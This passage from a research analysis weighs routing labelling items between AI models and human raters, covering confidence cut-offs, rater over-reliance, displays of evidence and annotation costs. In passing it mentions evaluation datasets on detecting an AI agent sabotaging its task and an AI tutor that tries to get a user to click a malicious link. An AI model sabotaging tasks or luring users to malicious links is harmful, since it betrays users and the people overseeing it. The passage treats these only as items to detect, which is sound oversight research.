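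The model was 19 points more accurate than the people. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items (the opportunity), so the model must have been right and the people wrong on about 28% (the risk). Unless the confidence scores separated these two cases, a referral that changed the result was about three times as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

The study compared three rules for referring items from the model to a person. The first refers an item when the model's score is below a cut-off. The second also requires the person's confidence to be above a cut-off, and the third requires it to be at least as high as the model's. The last two rules reached 69.3% accuracy, and the first reached 69.2%. The fitted rules left 93% to 99% of items with the model, which is reasonable when the odds are three to one against referral.

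Judging by the accuracy on each dataset, the routed system answered four more items correctly than the model alone, three of the 180 fact-lookup questions and one of the 88 graduate-level science questions. The gain on the science questions is doubtful because the researchers kept those questions in their source order, and the right answer was always option 1. They think this is unlikely to have mattered much, but a rater could have noticed the pattern.

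The study had too few items to distinguish a small gain from none. The researchers had calculated from the effect sizes in the Google DeepMind experiment that they would need 1,500 items to detect a similar gain, but they scored only 952 because they needed the rest for fitting. They estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed, compared with the 5% chance that such a test comes out positive when there is no effect.

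### Eight datasets and a harder bar

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, about a third of them without AI help. They fitted their rescaling curves and rules on 794 items and tested them on the other 3,163. They kept two of the eight datasets entirely in the test set to check whether the rules worked on a new kind of item.

The comparison covered 260 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, a confidence score, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of a model with a group of people. In half of them the people had AI assistance. Each configuration used whichever available routing rule did best on the test items, which favours routing, since a developer would have to choose the rule beforehand. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the model or the people, whichever was better.

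That average hides large differences between datasets. The table shows results for Sonnet paired with unassisted people, using the rule that compares their confidence scores. In this table, those scores are the share of Sonnet's five runs that agree and the share of the three raters who agree.

| What the raters judge | Test items | People | Sonnet | Routed | Gain over better source | Most possible |
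|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to fact-lookup questions | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 85.8% | +4.6 | 10.0 |
| Statements about cultures | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.2% | +1.5 | 10.9 |
| Whether a chatbot is lying | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% | +1.1 | 14.6 |
| Whether an agent is sabotaging its task | 106 | about 61% | 68.9% | 69.8% | +0.9 | 16.0 |
| Which reply a user preferred | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 52.4% | −1.0 | 17.0 |
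| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 47.5% | −1.7 | 11.3 |
| Bias and fairness questions | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | 79.3% | −5.2 | 6.9 |
| Whether a robot should refuse a task | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 79.3% | −5.5 | 3.5 |

Several of these differences amount to only a few items. The gain on sabotage is one transcript, and the loss on bias and fairness is three questions. The difference on the robot tasks looks more solid, but all the unassisted ratings there came from just 11 people, about 175 each, so the people's 84.7% depends heavily on who those 11 were.

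Across all test items, the routing rule was right on 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This is a net gain of 29 items, and its margin of error excludes zero. The gain came from fact-lookup questions (11 items) and questions about cultures (18 items). On the other six datasets, routing fixed as many items as it spoiled.

This pooled gain fits with an average loss of 0.3 points because the bar is different. The pooled comparison asks whether the router beats Sonnet, even on the robot tasks, where Sonnet is the worse source. There the routed system is one point better than Sonnet and 5.5 points worse than the people. Suppose a developer skipped item-by-item routing and simply gave the robot tasks and the lying dataset to people and everything else to Sonnet. She would have been right on 68.1% of the items, slightly more than the router. (This uses hindsight about which source is better,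 though a modest sample of gold labels from each dataset would usually reveal a gap as large as the one on the robot tasks.)

A plain cut-off on Sonnet's score saves labour, unlike the rule in the table. It referred just under 10% of items and gained 0.7 points over Sonnet, which is within the margin of error. With Gemini, the fitted cut-off referred only 54 of the 3,163 items. Another rule, a regression that uses both confidence scores to predict whether each source is right, kept every item with Gemini and so missed all 418 that only the people got right. A fitted rule keeps all or nearly all items with the model when the score doesn't identify any that the people are more likely to get right, which is why so many of the measured gains are close to zero.

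### Why did fact-checking gain more?

The confidence score that Jain and colleagues used does not seem clearly better than those in the other two studies. Their cut-off referred 47% of the sentences the model got wrong and 10% of those it got right. A score that only sorted sentences into those two groups would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.47 − 0.10) / 2, or about 0.68. The full score probably ranks better than that, but 0.68 isn't out of line with the best scores in the other two studies, which were 0.73 for Sonnet and about 0.80 for GPT-5-mini. Pooling several datasets inflates those two figures, so better ranking within a single task may still explain part of the result.

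Xu and colleagues looked separately at 122 test items on which the model was least confident within each dataset. These items were harder for the model, which got only 37.7% of them right, compared with 68.9% overall. But the people got only 35.2% right, so sending them the whole batch would not have improved accuracy.

| | Model on low-scoring items | People on low-scoring items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
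| 280 fact-checking sentences (Jain and colleagues) | 60.5% | 71.3% | +10.8 |
| 122 mixed items (Xu and colleagues) | 37.7% | 35.2% | −2.5 |

The mixed items are an example of the problem described earlier, in which a score with a respectable AUROC picks out items that are hard for everyone.

The kind of task seems to matter for the same reason. Among the 122 items, the people got 9 of the 20 fact-lookup questions right and the model got 6. On the reasoning puzzles, both were right less than 30% of the time. Fact lookup also gave the largest gain in the study of eight datasets and accounted for three of the four items gained in the study of nine sources. I suspect that someone without special training can make up for not knowing a fact by searching for ten minutes, but has no similar way to solve a logic puzzle that is too hard.

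When Shi and colleagues paired the people with Gemini on the same fact-lookup questions, the best rule gained only 0.4 points. Gemini was 9 points ahead of the people, but the Google DeepMind model was 7 points ahead of its raters and still benefited from routing. So neither a fact-checking task nor a small gap between the two sources is enough by itself for routing to help.

Web search may also have contributed to the gain. In the eight-dataset study, the models could search the web on two datasets, fact lookup and cultural knowledge, and these two supplied the whole net gain with Sonnet. A model that searches may give different answers across runs when its sources conflict or are thin, and a person can then look at further sources. A model answering from memory may give the same wrong answer in every run. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the datasets with search were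 also the ones about facts. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the same model the same questions with and without search and route both sets of answers to the same people.

Choosing the cut-off on the evaluation data probably inflated the Google DeepMind gain only a little. With about 33 usable runs per sentence, a typical sentence's score can take only 17 values, which left few cut-offs to choose from, and routing beat the model alone over a range of cut-offs below 0.74. The researchers later collected new ratings of the same sentences from a group with more practice. With the cut-off kept at 0.62, the routed system was right on 90.3% of them, so lucky ratings in the first experiment can't be the whole explanation. Luck in the model's scores remains possible, because the sentences and scores were the same both times.

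The choice of cut-off doesn't explain why the other studies gained so little, either. The agreement rule in the table of eight datasets has no cut-off to fit, and it still gained on facts and lost on robot tasks. Shi and colleagues did put their fitted rules at a disadvantage by using a single cut-off per model for all datasets, whereas a developer with one task would fit a cut-off to that task. But Xu and colleagues fitted cut-offs for each dataset, combining the three deception sets because they were small, and the gain was just as hard to find.

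A smaller difference between the studies is the number of ratings per item. The fact-checking sentences averaged 5.5 ratings each, while the later studies used three per item, and voting increased accuracy in the first experiment. But even a single unassisted rater from a second group was right on 69.3% of the 280 referred sentences, well above the model's 60.5%.

### Routing on something other than confidence

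The ceiling in the table of eight datasets is usually far above the gain, so there may be better signals than confidence. Shi and colleagues found one when they read through the disagreements on cultural knowledge. Each question has several proposed answers, almost always with exactly one true, and the rater marks each as true or false. The signal is whether Sonnet marked more than one as true. When it did, the people alone were right on 96 questions and Sonnet alone on 23. When it marked exactly one, the people alone were right on 20 and Sonnet alone on 133.

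Sending people only the questions on which Sonnet marked several answers true would have gained 73 correct answers out of 1,227, or about 6 points. That is roughly four times the gain from comparing confidence scores and more than half the gain from a perfect router. But this rule exploits a quirk of the answer key, and telling Sonnet that one answer is usually right would probably give much of the same benefit. The rule also comes from the same questions it would be scored on.

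Patterns in who answers which questions better don't transfer well to new settings. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to catch social manipulation and could answer questions that needed a single web search, while the model was better at spotting technical sabotage and at questions that required linking several facts. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into a prompt for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the model should answer. Across the eight datasets, this router was on average 1.1 points less accurate than the model alone and 15 points less accurate than a perfect router. It was 4.6 points more accurate than the model on the lying dataset, where asking only people would have added another 7 points, and 6.9 points less accurate than the model on cultural knowledge. Its decisions were also unstable. When the researchers added eight worked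 examples to the prompt, the router switched 20 of 54 logic puzzles between the person and the model because it now described the same puzzles as a different kind of task.

They also trained a router directly on which source had been right, using 794 questions with human answers. It reads the internal state of Qwen 3.5 9B after the question and before the answer. Qwen is a small model and was less accurate than the people on five of the eight datasets, so the router sent 95.8% of the questions to people. Compared with always asking people, it gained 36 right answers by choosing Qwen and lost 23, a net gain of 13 on more than 3,000 questions.

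The routed system's clearest gain was on the 238 reasoning puzzles, where it got 105 right, compared with 96 for Qwen and 95 for the people. It sent nearly all the questions about pronouns and cartoon captions to people, and most of the puzzles about who is telling the truth to Qwen. But within each of the five puzzle types, it never beat the better of the two. It had learned to recognise the type of question, and a developer could get the same benefit by sorting the puzzles by type and checking a sample of each against gold labels.

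## What help should non-experts get on the items the model passes on?

In the comparisons so far, people judged the referred items without help from the model. The developer already has the model's work on every item and could show some of it to raters at almost no cost, but referral selects the items on which that work is weakest. On the 280 sentences that Jain and colleagues referred, a rater who copied the model's verdicts would be right 60.5% of the time, less often than raters were on their own.

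Help that reveals an answer usually has two effects. It raises the rater's accuracy on items where the model is right and lowers it where the model is wrong. If the model is right on a share *p* of the items, then

change in accuracy = *p* × (gain where the model is right) − (1 − *p*) × (loss where the model is wrong)

The loss comes from over-reliance, when a rater accepts a wrong answer from the model that they would have got right alone. The model's accuracy, *p*, is about 0.92 on the sentences it keeps, so the loss hardly matters there. On the sentences it refers, *p* is about 0.6, and the loss has two-thirds of the weight of the gain from the model's correct answers.

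### Ten ways to show the same research

The fact-checking model wrote its output in fixed sections, so Jain and colleagues could show or hide each one. For the sentence about algae, a rater might see some or all of these:

- the search queries, with links and snippets from the pages they returned
- evidence, meaning the few quotes the model selected, copied word for word from those pages
- reasoning, which lists the claims in the sentence and explains how the quotes bear on each
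- verdicts on each claim and on the whole sentence
- the confidence score, as a word and a number, such as "low (58%)"

The researchers divided a pool of Prolific raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different selections from this list, and one saw a "debate" made up of one output with arguments that the sentence was accurate and another with arguments that it was inaccurate. Every display warned that the material could be misleading.

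Only one display beat working alone by a statistically significant margin. It showed the search results and the quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict. The table compares it with a display that showed everything except the confidence score.

| What the rater saw | All 280 referred sentences | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
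| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% for the unassisted group, the figure quoted earlier, but 67.3% is the one that fits its own breakdown.)

Raters who saw the model's verdicts and reasoning did best where the model was right but much worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing raters evidence helped less where the model was right and did no harm where it was wrong.

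Which display is better therefore depends on how often the model is right. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same on other items, the display with verdicts would do better than the evidence display once the model was right on more than about 74% of them. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence at higher confidence scores. Using a different display for each band of scores gave no improvement, probably because at the higher scores the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

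Raters over-relied on the model's verdicts even when these were marked as doubtful. Those who saw the verdict with its confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences the model got wrong, even though every score in this set was 0.62 or lower. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on those sentences, but not significantly. The debate caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help where the model was right either, and raters who saw it had the lowest overall accuracy of the ten groups, at 64.9%. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate in general.

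Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

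Evidence can help a rater even when the model's verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues classed the model as right or wrong by its final verdict alone, so a model classed as wrong may still have found the right page and quoted the right passage, then misread it. A rater who sees only the passage can read it correctly. The evidence display gives raters the part of the model's work that they can check by reading two sentences.

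The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The comparison between evidence and no help has a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers tested nine displays. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be close to one in five. The evidence that showing verdicts with reasoning causes over-reliance is stronger (p < 0.001).

### Practice did as much as evidence

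The experiment with ten groups had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues tested the evidence display again with 264 people. The routed system reached 91.3% with their majority votes, compared with 89.3% with unassisted majority votes.

But the two figures come from different rounds. The unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, while the evidence run was open to everyone who had taken part in earlier rounds. By then many raters had more experience with the task, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the gain.

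A final round tested this by collecting new ratings under four conditions at the same time. The raters had become better fact-checkers. On the referred sentences, single unassisted raters were now right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier group was with evidence. The table gives the routed system's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, using majority votes for the referred ones.

| Who settles the referred sentences | Routed system |
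|---|---|
| Nobody (model alone on everything) | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters, first round | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, middle round | 91.3% |
| Unassisted raters, final round | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, final round | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts, final round | 89.3% |
| Raters with all of that and the confidence score, final round | 88.9% |

In the final round, evidence added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fullest display made single raters significantly less accurate on the referred sentences, at 70.0% against 74.1%. Every group was still more accurate than the model on those sentences, so routing helped.

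The final round is also an imperfect test. Each sentence had about 3.6 ratings, fewer than in the earlier rounds, which limits what voting can add. People could also take part in more than one condition, so some "unassisted" raters may have learned from the model's displays. Still, it is the only comparison that collected both sets of majority votes at the same time. Showing evidence may gain several points per rating for a developer whose raters do one session and leave, but probably less for one who keeps the same raters for months. The second developer also has to keep testing, because a display that helps beginners can hold them back later.

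Better help could also change how many items the model should refer, since the break-even rule depends on the rater's accuracy. The effect was small, and the best cut-offs for the four conditions in the final round were all between about 0.62 and 0.72.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help that revealed more of the model's conclusions. In one, Claude Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The interface shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not simply take the top one. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks and filled in its own answers where repeated runs agreed. The rater answered the remaining subtasks and could edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then assembled a final answer for the rater to review.

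Committee accuracy over all 3,957 items barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But the set of items the people got right did change. The table divides the items by whether the assisting model was right when it answered alone.

| | Model right: alone | Model right: with help | Model wrong: alone | Model wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 76.3% | 83.6% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
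| Subtasks (Gemini) | 77.6% | 89.1% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The columns on the right are the ones that matter for routing. With candidate answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all items to about 7%, which would have lowered a perfect router's accuracy from 78% to about 72%. A developer who looked only at the raters' overall accuracy would have missed this.

Assistance also lowered accuracy on unsafe plans, which safety testing is meant to catch. Unassisted committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for household robots. They correctly judged 81.2% when given candidate answers and 84.9% when given subtasks, though their accuracy on safe plans rose.

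Raters rarely noticed when the leading candidate was wrong, even though they were shown several candidates to help them do so. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one on the lying dataset, and 16% on the dataset of user preferences. The subtask method was meant to give people the parts where Gemini's confidence was low, but on questions about cultures Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions the rater had nothing left to answer and was mostly reviewing Gemini's work.

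Shi and colleagues applied the rule that keeps the model's answer unless the rater's confidence is higher. Most of the benefit of assistance disappeared, because that benefit came on items where the system would have used the model's answer anyway. On items the model got wrong, the routed system was still 7.2 points less accurate when raters saw candidate answers than when they had no help. With subtask help it was 1.7 points less accurate, which is within the margin of error. Raters who had help with subtasks were also more confident, so the system used their answers more often, but it was no more accurate.

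These numbers may not carry over directly to a routed system. People had help on every item, not only those the model would refer. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models they were compared with could on the fact-lookup and cultural questions. That probably explains much of the worst result, a 26.3-point drop on fact lookup with candidate answers.

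Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, for the 122 test items on which the model was least confident. Single raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Raters gained 17.4 points on items the model got right, but only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, which is within the margin of error. The accuracy of the whole routed system stayed at 69.3%.

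Where the model was wrong, raters who saw the two answers did no worse than unassisted raters, so the pattern the paper describes as over-reliance isn't over-reliance in the stricter sense used by Jain and colleagues. Other evidence suggests that raters did follow the model too readily. When the model was wrong, 61.0% of responses still adopted one of its suggestions, and only 22.0% of those were right, compared with 28.9% of the responses that rejected the suggestions.

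Subtasks did worse than no help, at 26.3%. Results varied widely by type of item, although each type had few items. On the 20 fact-lookup questions, the share of single answers that were right rose from 31.7% to 49.2%, because a question such as "who won the election in the year this person was born?" splits into separate searches. On the 17 transcripts of possible deception, the method got none right. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

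Xu and colleagues also read the items on which suggestions changed people's answers. Suggestions helped when they made an answer easy to check, for example by telling a rater what to look for in a long story. They did harm on tedious tasks, such as evaluating long nested true-or-false expressions, where copying an answer is much easier than verifying it. Quoted evidence helps in a similar way to the good suggestions, because it narrows the search but leaves the judgement to the rater.

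This leaves open what a developer should show for a logic puzzle, where there may be nothing to quote. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own answer before showing them any advice, which reduced over-reliance in earlier work on other tasks. None of these three studies tested this approach.

### How referral itself affects people

Referral can change a rater's judgement even if she sees none of the model's work. Most methods for learning to defer assume it doesn't, because they estimate a person's accuracy from labels she gave in ordinary conditions and then apply that estimate to referred items.

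Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this assumption on wildlife conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They varied whether people were told the AI's prediction and whether they were told that the AI had deferred to them. People were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but not the prediction. A plausible reason is that people look more carefully when the deferral message marks an item as hard, but rely on the prediction if they have it. This fits the fact-checking results, in which a low confidence score did not protect raters who also saw the verdict.

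Clinicians reacted differently in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), which asked 259 of them to diagnose and treat hospital patients in written cases. They were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians so, their accuracy recovered to 64%.

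The kinds of mistakes clinicians made also changed, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't show. Clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than those who had no AI at all. Perhaps they took the lack of a warning as mild evidence that nothing was wrong, though the experiment doesn't establish why. The accuracy figures have margins of error of about ten points either way, so the recovery to 64% is also approximate.

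The wording of a referral matters as much as the decision to refer. When the model's job is to raise alarms, as in content moderation or checking an AI agent for sabotage, raters can easily confuse "the system could not decide" with "the system found nothing". A missed problem in these tasks usually does more harm than a false alarm, so developers should count misses and false alarms separately for referred items. They should also measure raters' accuracy with the exact message raters will see in use, and set the cut-offs from that measurement.

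### What does a prediction add once the confident items are gone?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) treat automation and assistance as one design problem. For each item, the designer can let the AI decide, leave a person to decide alone, or show the person the AI's prediction. They measure how accurately people decide when shown predictions of different strengths, and derive the best policy from those measurements without a theory of how people think.

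In an online fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the items on which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, together with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from automation, and showing people the prediction on the remaining items added a negligible amount.

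A small calculation shows why this is likely. The algae sentence had a confidence score of 0.58. Suppose this is the true chance that the model's label is right, the rater is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the rater is right 68% of the time, so she should keep her own answer, and when they agree she has nothing to change. The prediction can improve her answer only if she knows she is close to guessing, in which case following the model makes her right 58% of the time instead of 50%.

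People gave the AI too little weight here and too much in the experiments on verdicts and reasoning, and the same group of raters can make both mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning still rejected about one in seven of its correct verdicts, and they accepted many wrong ones. A rater who can't tell which verdicts are right will make both mistakes, and telling her to trust the model more or less will only reduce one kind by increasing the other.

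The negligible benefit applies to showing people a prediction, which by definition contains little information on an uncertain item. Search results and quotes, however, can give a rater information she didn't have, even when the model could not draw a conclusion from them. That would explain why evidence helped inexperienced raters on the referred sentences, and why it stopped helping once they had learned to find the same pages themselves.

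## How much does routing save?

Developers usually state the saving from routing as the share of items that no person labels. By that measure, Jain and colleagues saved 85%, because their model labeled 1,638 of 1,918 sentences itself. But a routed system has costs besides ordinary ratings, and the items it sends to people tend to take longer to label.

### The full bill

The cost of a routed system is a sum of five terms:

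total = *N* × *m* + *R* × *n* × *c* + *X* × *e* + *G* × *g* + *A* × *g*

The model processes all *N* items at a cost of *m* each, including those it refers. Non-experts rate *R* items *n* times each, at *c* per rating, and experts label *X* items at *e* each. The developer also buys *G* gold labels to set the cut-offs and another *A* to check a random sample of kept items for errors, at *g* per label. A developer who reports only the share of items handled without a person treats *m*, *G* and *A* as zero.

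The model's cost per item is tiny if it labels each item once. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, about a tenth of a cent each. Crowdworkers cost 8.3 cents per comment. But at the same price per run, a confidence score based on agreement across 50 runs would cost about 5 cents per comment, more than half the price of the human label.

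The cost of the gold labels affects the saving more. Hakimi and colleagues compared human and model labels as training data for small classifiers and put the cost of model labels at about a tenth of the human cost ($28 against $316). Neither figure includes the human labels on the 1,200 comments used to test the classifiers. The $316 is the training comments' share of the $416 spent on all human labelling, split evenly by comment. But several people judged each test comment, so the test set took 4,350 of the study's 8,150 human judgements, or about $222 if every judgement cost the same. A developer who trains on the model's labels still needs those test labels, which brings the total to about $250. Compared with $416 for the human route, the saving is then 40% rather than 90%.

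The sum leaves out some costs because they don't grow with the number of items. Jain and colleagues built a tutorial to train raters, who wrote demonstrations for the model and compared its outputs. Hakimi and colleagues left out design work for both the humans and the model, which is reasonable because they used the human guidelines word for word as the model's prompt.

### An estimate in hours

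Jain and colleagues reported no costs, but they did record how fast people worked. In the first experiment, unassisted raters covering all 1,918 sentences produced 25.2 ratings an hour. Raters who had the model's evidence, and who saw only sentences with a confidence score of 0.75 or lower, produced 14.8 an hour. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the work comes to

people rate everything: 1,918 × 5.5 / 25.2 = 419 hours

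people rate the referred sentences: 280 × 5.5 / 14.8 = 104 hours

So routing removes 85% of the sentences from people but only 75% of the hours.

The 14.8 figure comes from 611 sentences. The 280 referred sentences are the least certain of these, so the true pace on them could be even slower. But the raters may have slowed down for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In the final round, when they judged the whole set again, they averaged 13.0 ratings an hour across the four conditions. If that pace applies both with and without routing, the work takes 118 hours with routing and 811 without, and the saving is again 85%. Both estimates count only usable ratings. The first experiment took about 790 paid hours because the researchers discarded everything after each person's first 28 sentences.

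The estimate should also include the work of gold labelling and an audit. Suppose three trained raters, also working at 14.8 ratings an hour, label 500 random sentences to set the cut-off and later check 300 sentences that were not referred. The 500 sentences then need no further work. The table compares this job with one of 50,000 sentences that has the same share of referrals.

| Human work, in hours | 1,918 sentences | 50,000 sentences |
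|---|---|---|
| People rate everything | 419 | 10,913 |
| Ratings on referred sentences | 77 | 2,685 |
| Gold labels for the cut-off | 101 | 101 |
| Audit of kept sentences | 61 | 61 |
| Routed system, total | 239 | 2,848 |
| Saving | 43% | 74% |

With these assumptions, the routed system takes more hours than people working alone if the job has fewer than about 820 sentences. Trained raters also charge more per hour than a crowd, so the small job looks worse than 43% when measured in money.

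These comparisons are with people rating everything, which was less accurate on these sentences than using the model alone (80.6% against 87.7%). Routing costs more than using the model alone. The 104 hours of rating raised accuracy on the referred sentences from 60.5% to 84.5%, which is about 67 more correct labels, or roughly an hour and a half of rating for each. At the rate Hakimi and colleagues paid, £9 an hour plus a platform fee of a third, that is about $25 per additional correct label.

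### What a label costs in 2026

Two other studies give prices for human labels. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had crowdworkers, students, experts and a model mark the aspects of a restaurant that German reviewers praised or criticised. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had people and more than 40 model configurations judge whether "they" in a Reddit comment was plural, generic or about one specific person.

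| Task | People, per item | Model, per item |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments (Hakimi and colleagues) | $0.083, mostly one judgement | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| Restaurant reviews (Donhauser and colleagues) | £0.41 (about $0.55), three judgements | at most $0.0025 (self-hosted); about $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Meaning of "they" (Hartmann) | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable label | none given |

Hartmann's two figures differ because he had to pay all 41 crowdworkers but kept the answers of only 18. Local students cost $0.69 per label. Hartmann counts them as cheaper than crowdworkers per usable label, though only two of the seven students passed the selection he applied to the crowd. He did not estimate the models' cost, arguing that current prices understate it because AI companies sell their services at a loss.

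The price of a human label depends mostly on how long the item takes, so a developer can't use the price per label from a study of a different task. Hakimi and colleagues paid for about 10 seconds per judgement in their main round, on comments with a median length of 14 words. Hartmann's annotators needed one to two hours per 100 comments, or 36 to 72 seconds each. A fact-checking rating with evidence took about four minutes. At the TikTok raters' hourly pay, 5.5 such ratings per sentence would cost nearly $6.

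Model prices vary even more, and an expensive model can erase the saving. If a human answer costs $0.55 and the model's costs $0.36 on every item, routing is cheaper than using people alone only when the model keeps more than 65% of the items. The self-hosted model needs to keep only about half a percent.

### A saving of up to 45%

Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, report reducing human effort by 24% to 45% with "no considerable quality degradation". Their items are clarification panes, the questions with clickable options that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous. Crowdworkers had already rated 1,034 of them from 1 to 5 on five scales, such as overall preference and how well the options cover the query.

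Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, each gave a rating and a stated confidence. The system took the most common rating. It kept that rating if the average confidence was high enough and the four confidences were close together, and otherwise referred the item. To choose the two cut-offs, the researchers used a tenth of the items with human labels and looked for the least human effort that still gave a weighted kappa of 0.7. (Kappa measures agreement with the crowd beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, and the weighted version penalises large mismatches more.)

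The reported savings exclude the first tenth of the items, which humans labeled. Counting those labels lowers the savings to about 22% to 40%.

The quality claim has a bigger problem, because no person rated anything during the test. For each referred item, the researchers filled in the existing crowd label, which was also the label they scored against. Every referred item therefore counted as right, and every mismatch was on an item the system kept. On the preference scale, the system kept about 465 items, and 239 of the 1,034 final ratings differed from the crowd's, so at least half of the kept ratings were wrong. Most were off by a single point, which lowers weighted kappa very little. On the coverage scale, about 70% of the kept ratings were wrong. Counting every referred item as right also explains how the finished sets reached kappas of 0.76 to 0.85 although no single model scored above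 0.38 on its own.

The saving also depends on how much agreement is required. The researchers could have saved 60% instead of 26%, measured by coverage, if they had accepted a kappa of 0.72 rather than 0.84. The models are old, and stronger ones would probably let the system keep more items at the same kappa.

### Preference data for reward models

AI developers buy many of their human labels as preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. They use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide a chatbot's training. A router for this data decides whether a person or a model compares each pair, and it is judged by the quality of the resulting reward model.

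Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, started with 10,000 pairs that both people and a language model had compared. They trained a predictor to estimate how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and model labels, then chose the mixture with the best predicted result. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, that mixture did 7% to 13% better than either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Training the router took 10,000 human comparisons, so a developer saves only by reusing it on further data. The researchers found that the router also worked on preference datasets it had not been trained on.

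*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. It uses the distribution of the reward model's scores to find pairs the labelling model probably got wrong, people correct those, and the cycle repeats. On two public datasets, the method matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Because it doesn't rely on the labelling model's own confidence, it can in principle catch a wrong label that model was sure about. It is less likely to catch a mistake the labelling model makes consistently, because the reward model learns from the same labels.

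More recent results are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues tested routing on predicting which of two replies a user had preferred. The routed system was slightly less accurate than Claude Sonnet alone, and the human raters were less accurate than either. Raters may be unable to tell which reply someone else preferred, in which case paying them to judge the uncertain pairs would improve accuracy very little.

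Hakimi and colleagues tested a related idea, active learning, in which a classifier picks the items it would learn most from and people label them. Of four selection methods, two based on the classifier's uncertainty and two on variety, none reliably beat choosing comments at random, though an earlier filter had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration, which left less room for selection to help. Labelling more comments helped more. The model labelled the whole pool for $28, and on three of the four base models this gave better classifiers than 530 selected human labels, which cost $44.

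However, training a classifier on cheap labels from a model can raise costs later, because a developer who routes the classifier's output by confidence will refer fewer of its mistakes for review. Classifiers trained on human labels assigned more than 90% confidence to 2% to 14% of their mistakes. The range was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% for those trained on labels from the open model Qwen3.5.

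### Reported savings side by side

| Study | Year | Task | What counts as human cost | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 2025 | fact-checking | hours of crowd rating (the estimate above, without gold labels or audit) | 75% | 91.3% right, against 80.6% for people alone |
| Tavakoli and Zamani | 2025 | rating search clarifications | items referred, without the tenth used for cut-offs | 24–45% | kappa 0.76–0.85, with referred items always right |
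| Candès and colleagues | 2025 | three text-labelling tasks | expert labels | 14–28% | within a limit of 5% wrong |
| *RLTHF* | 2025 | preference pairs | human comparisons | 93–94% | level with full human labelling |
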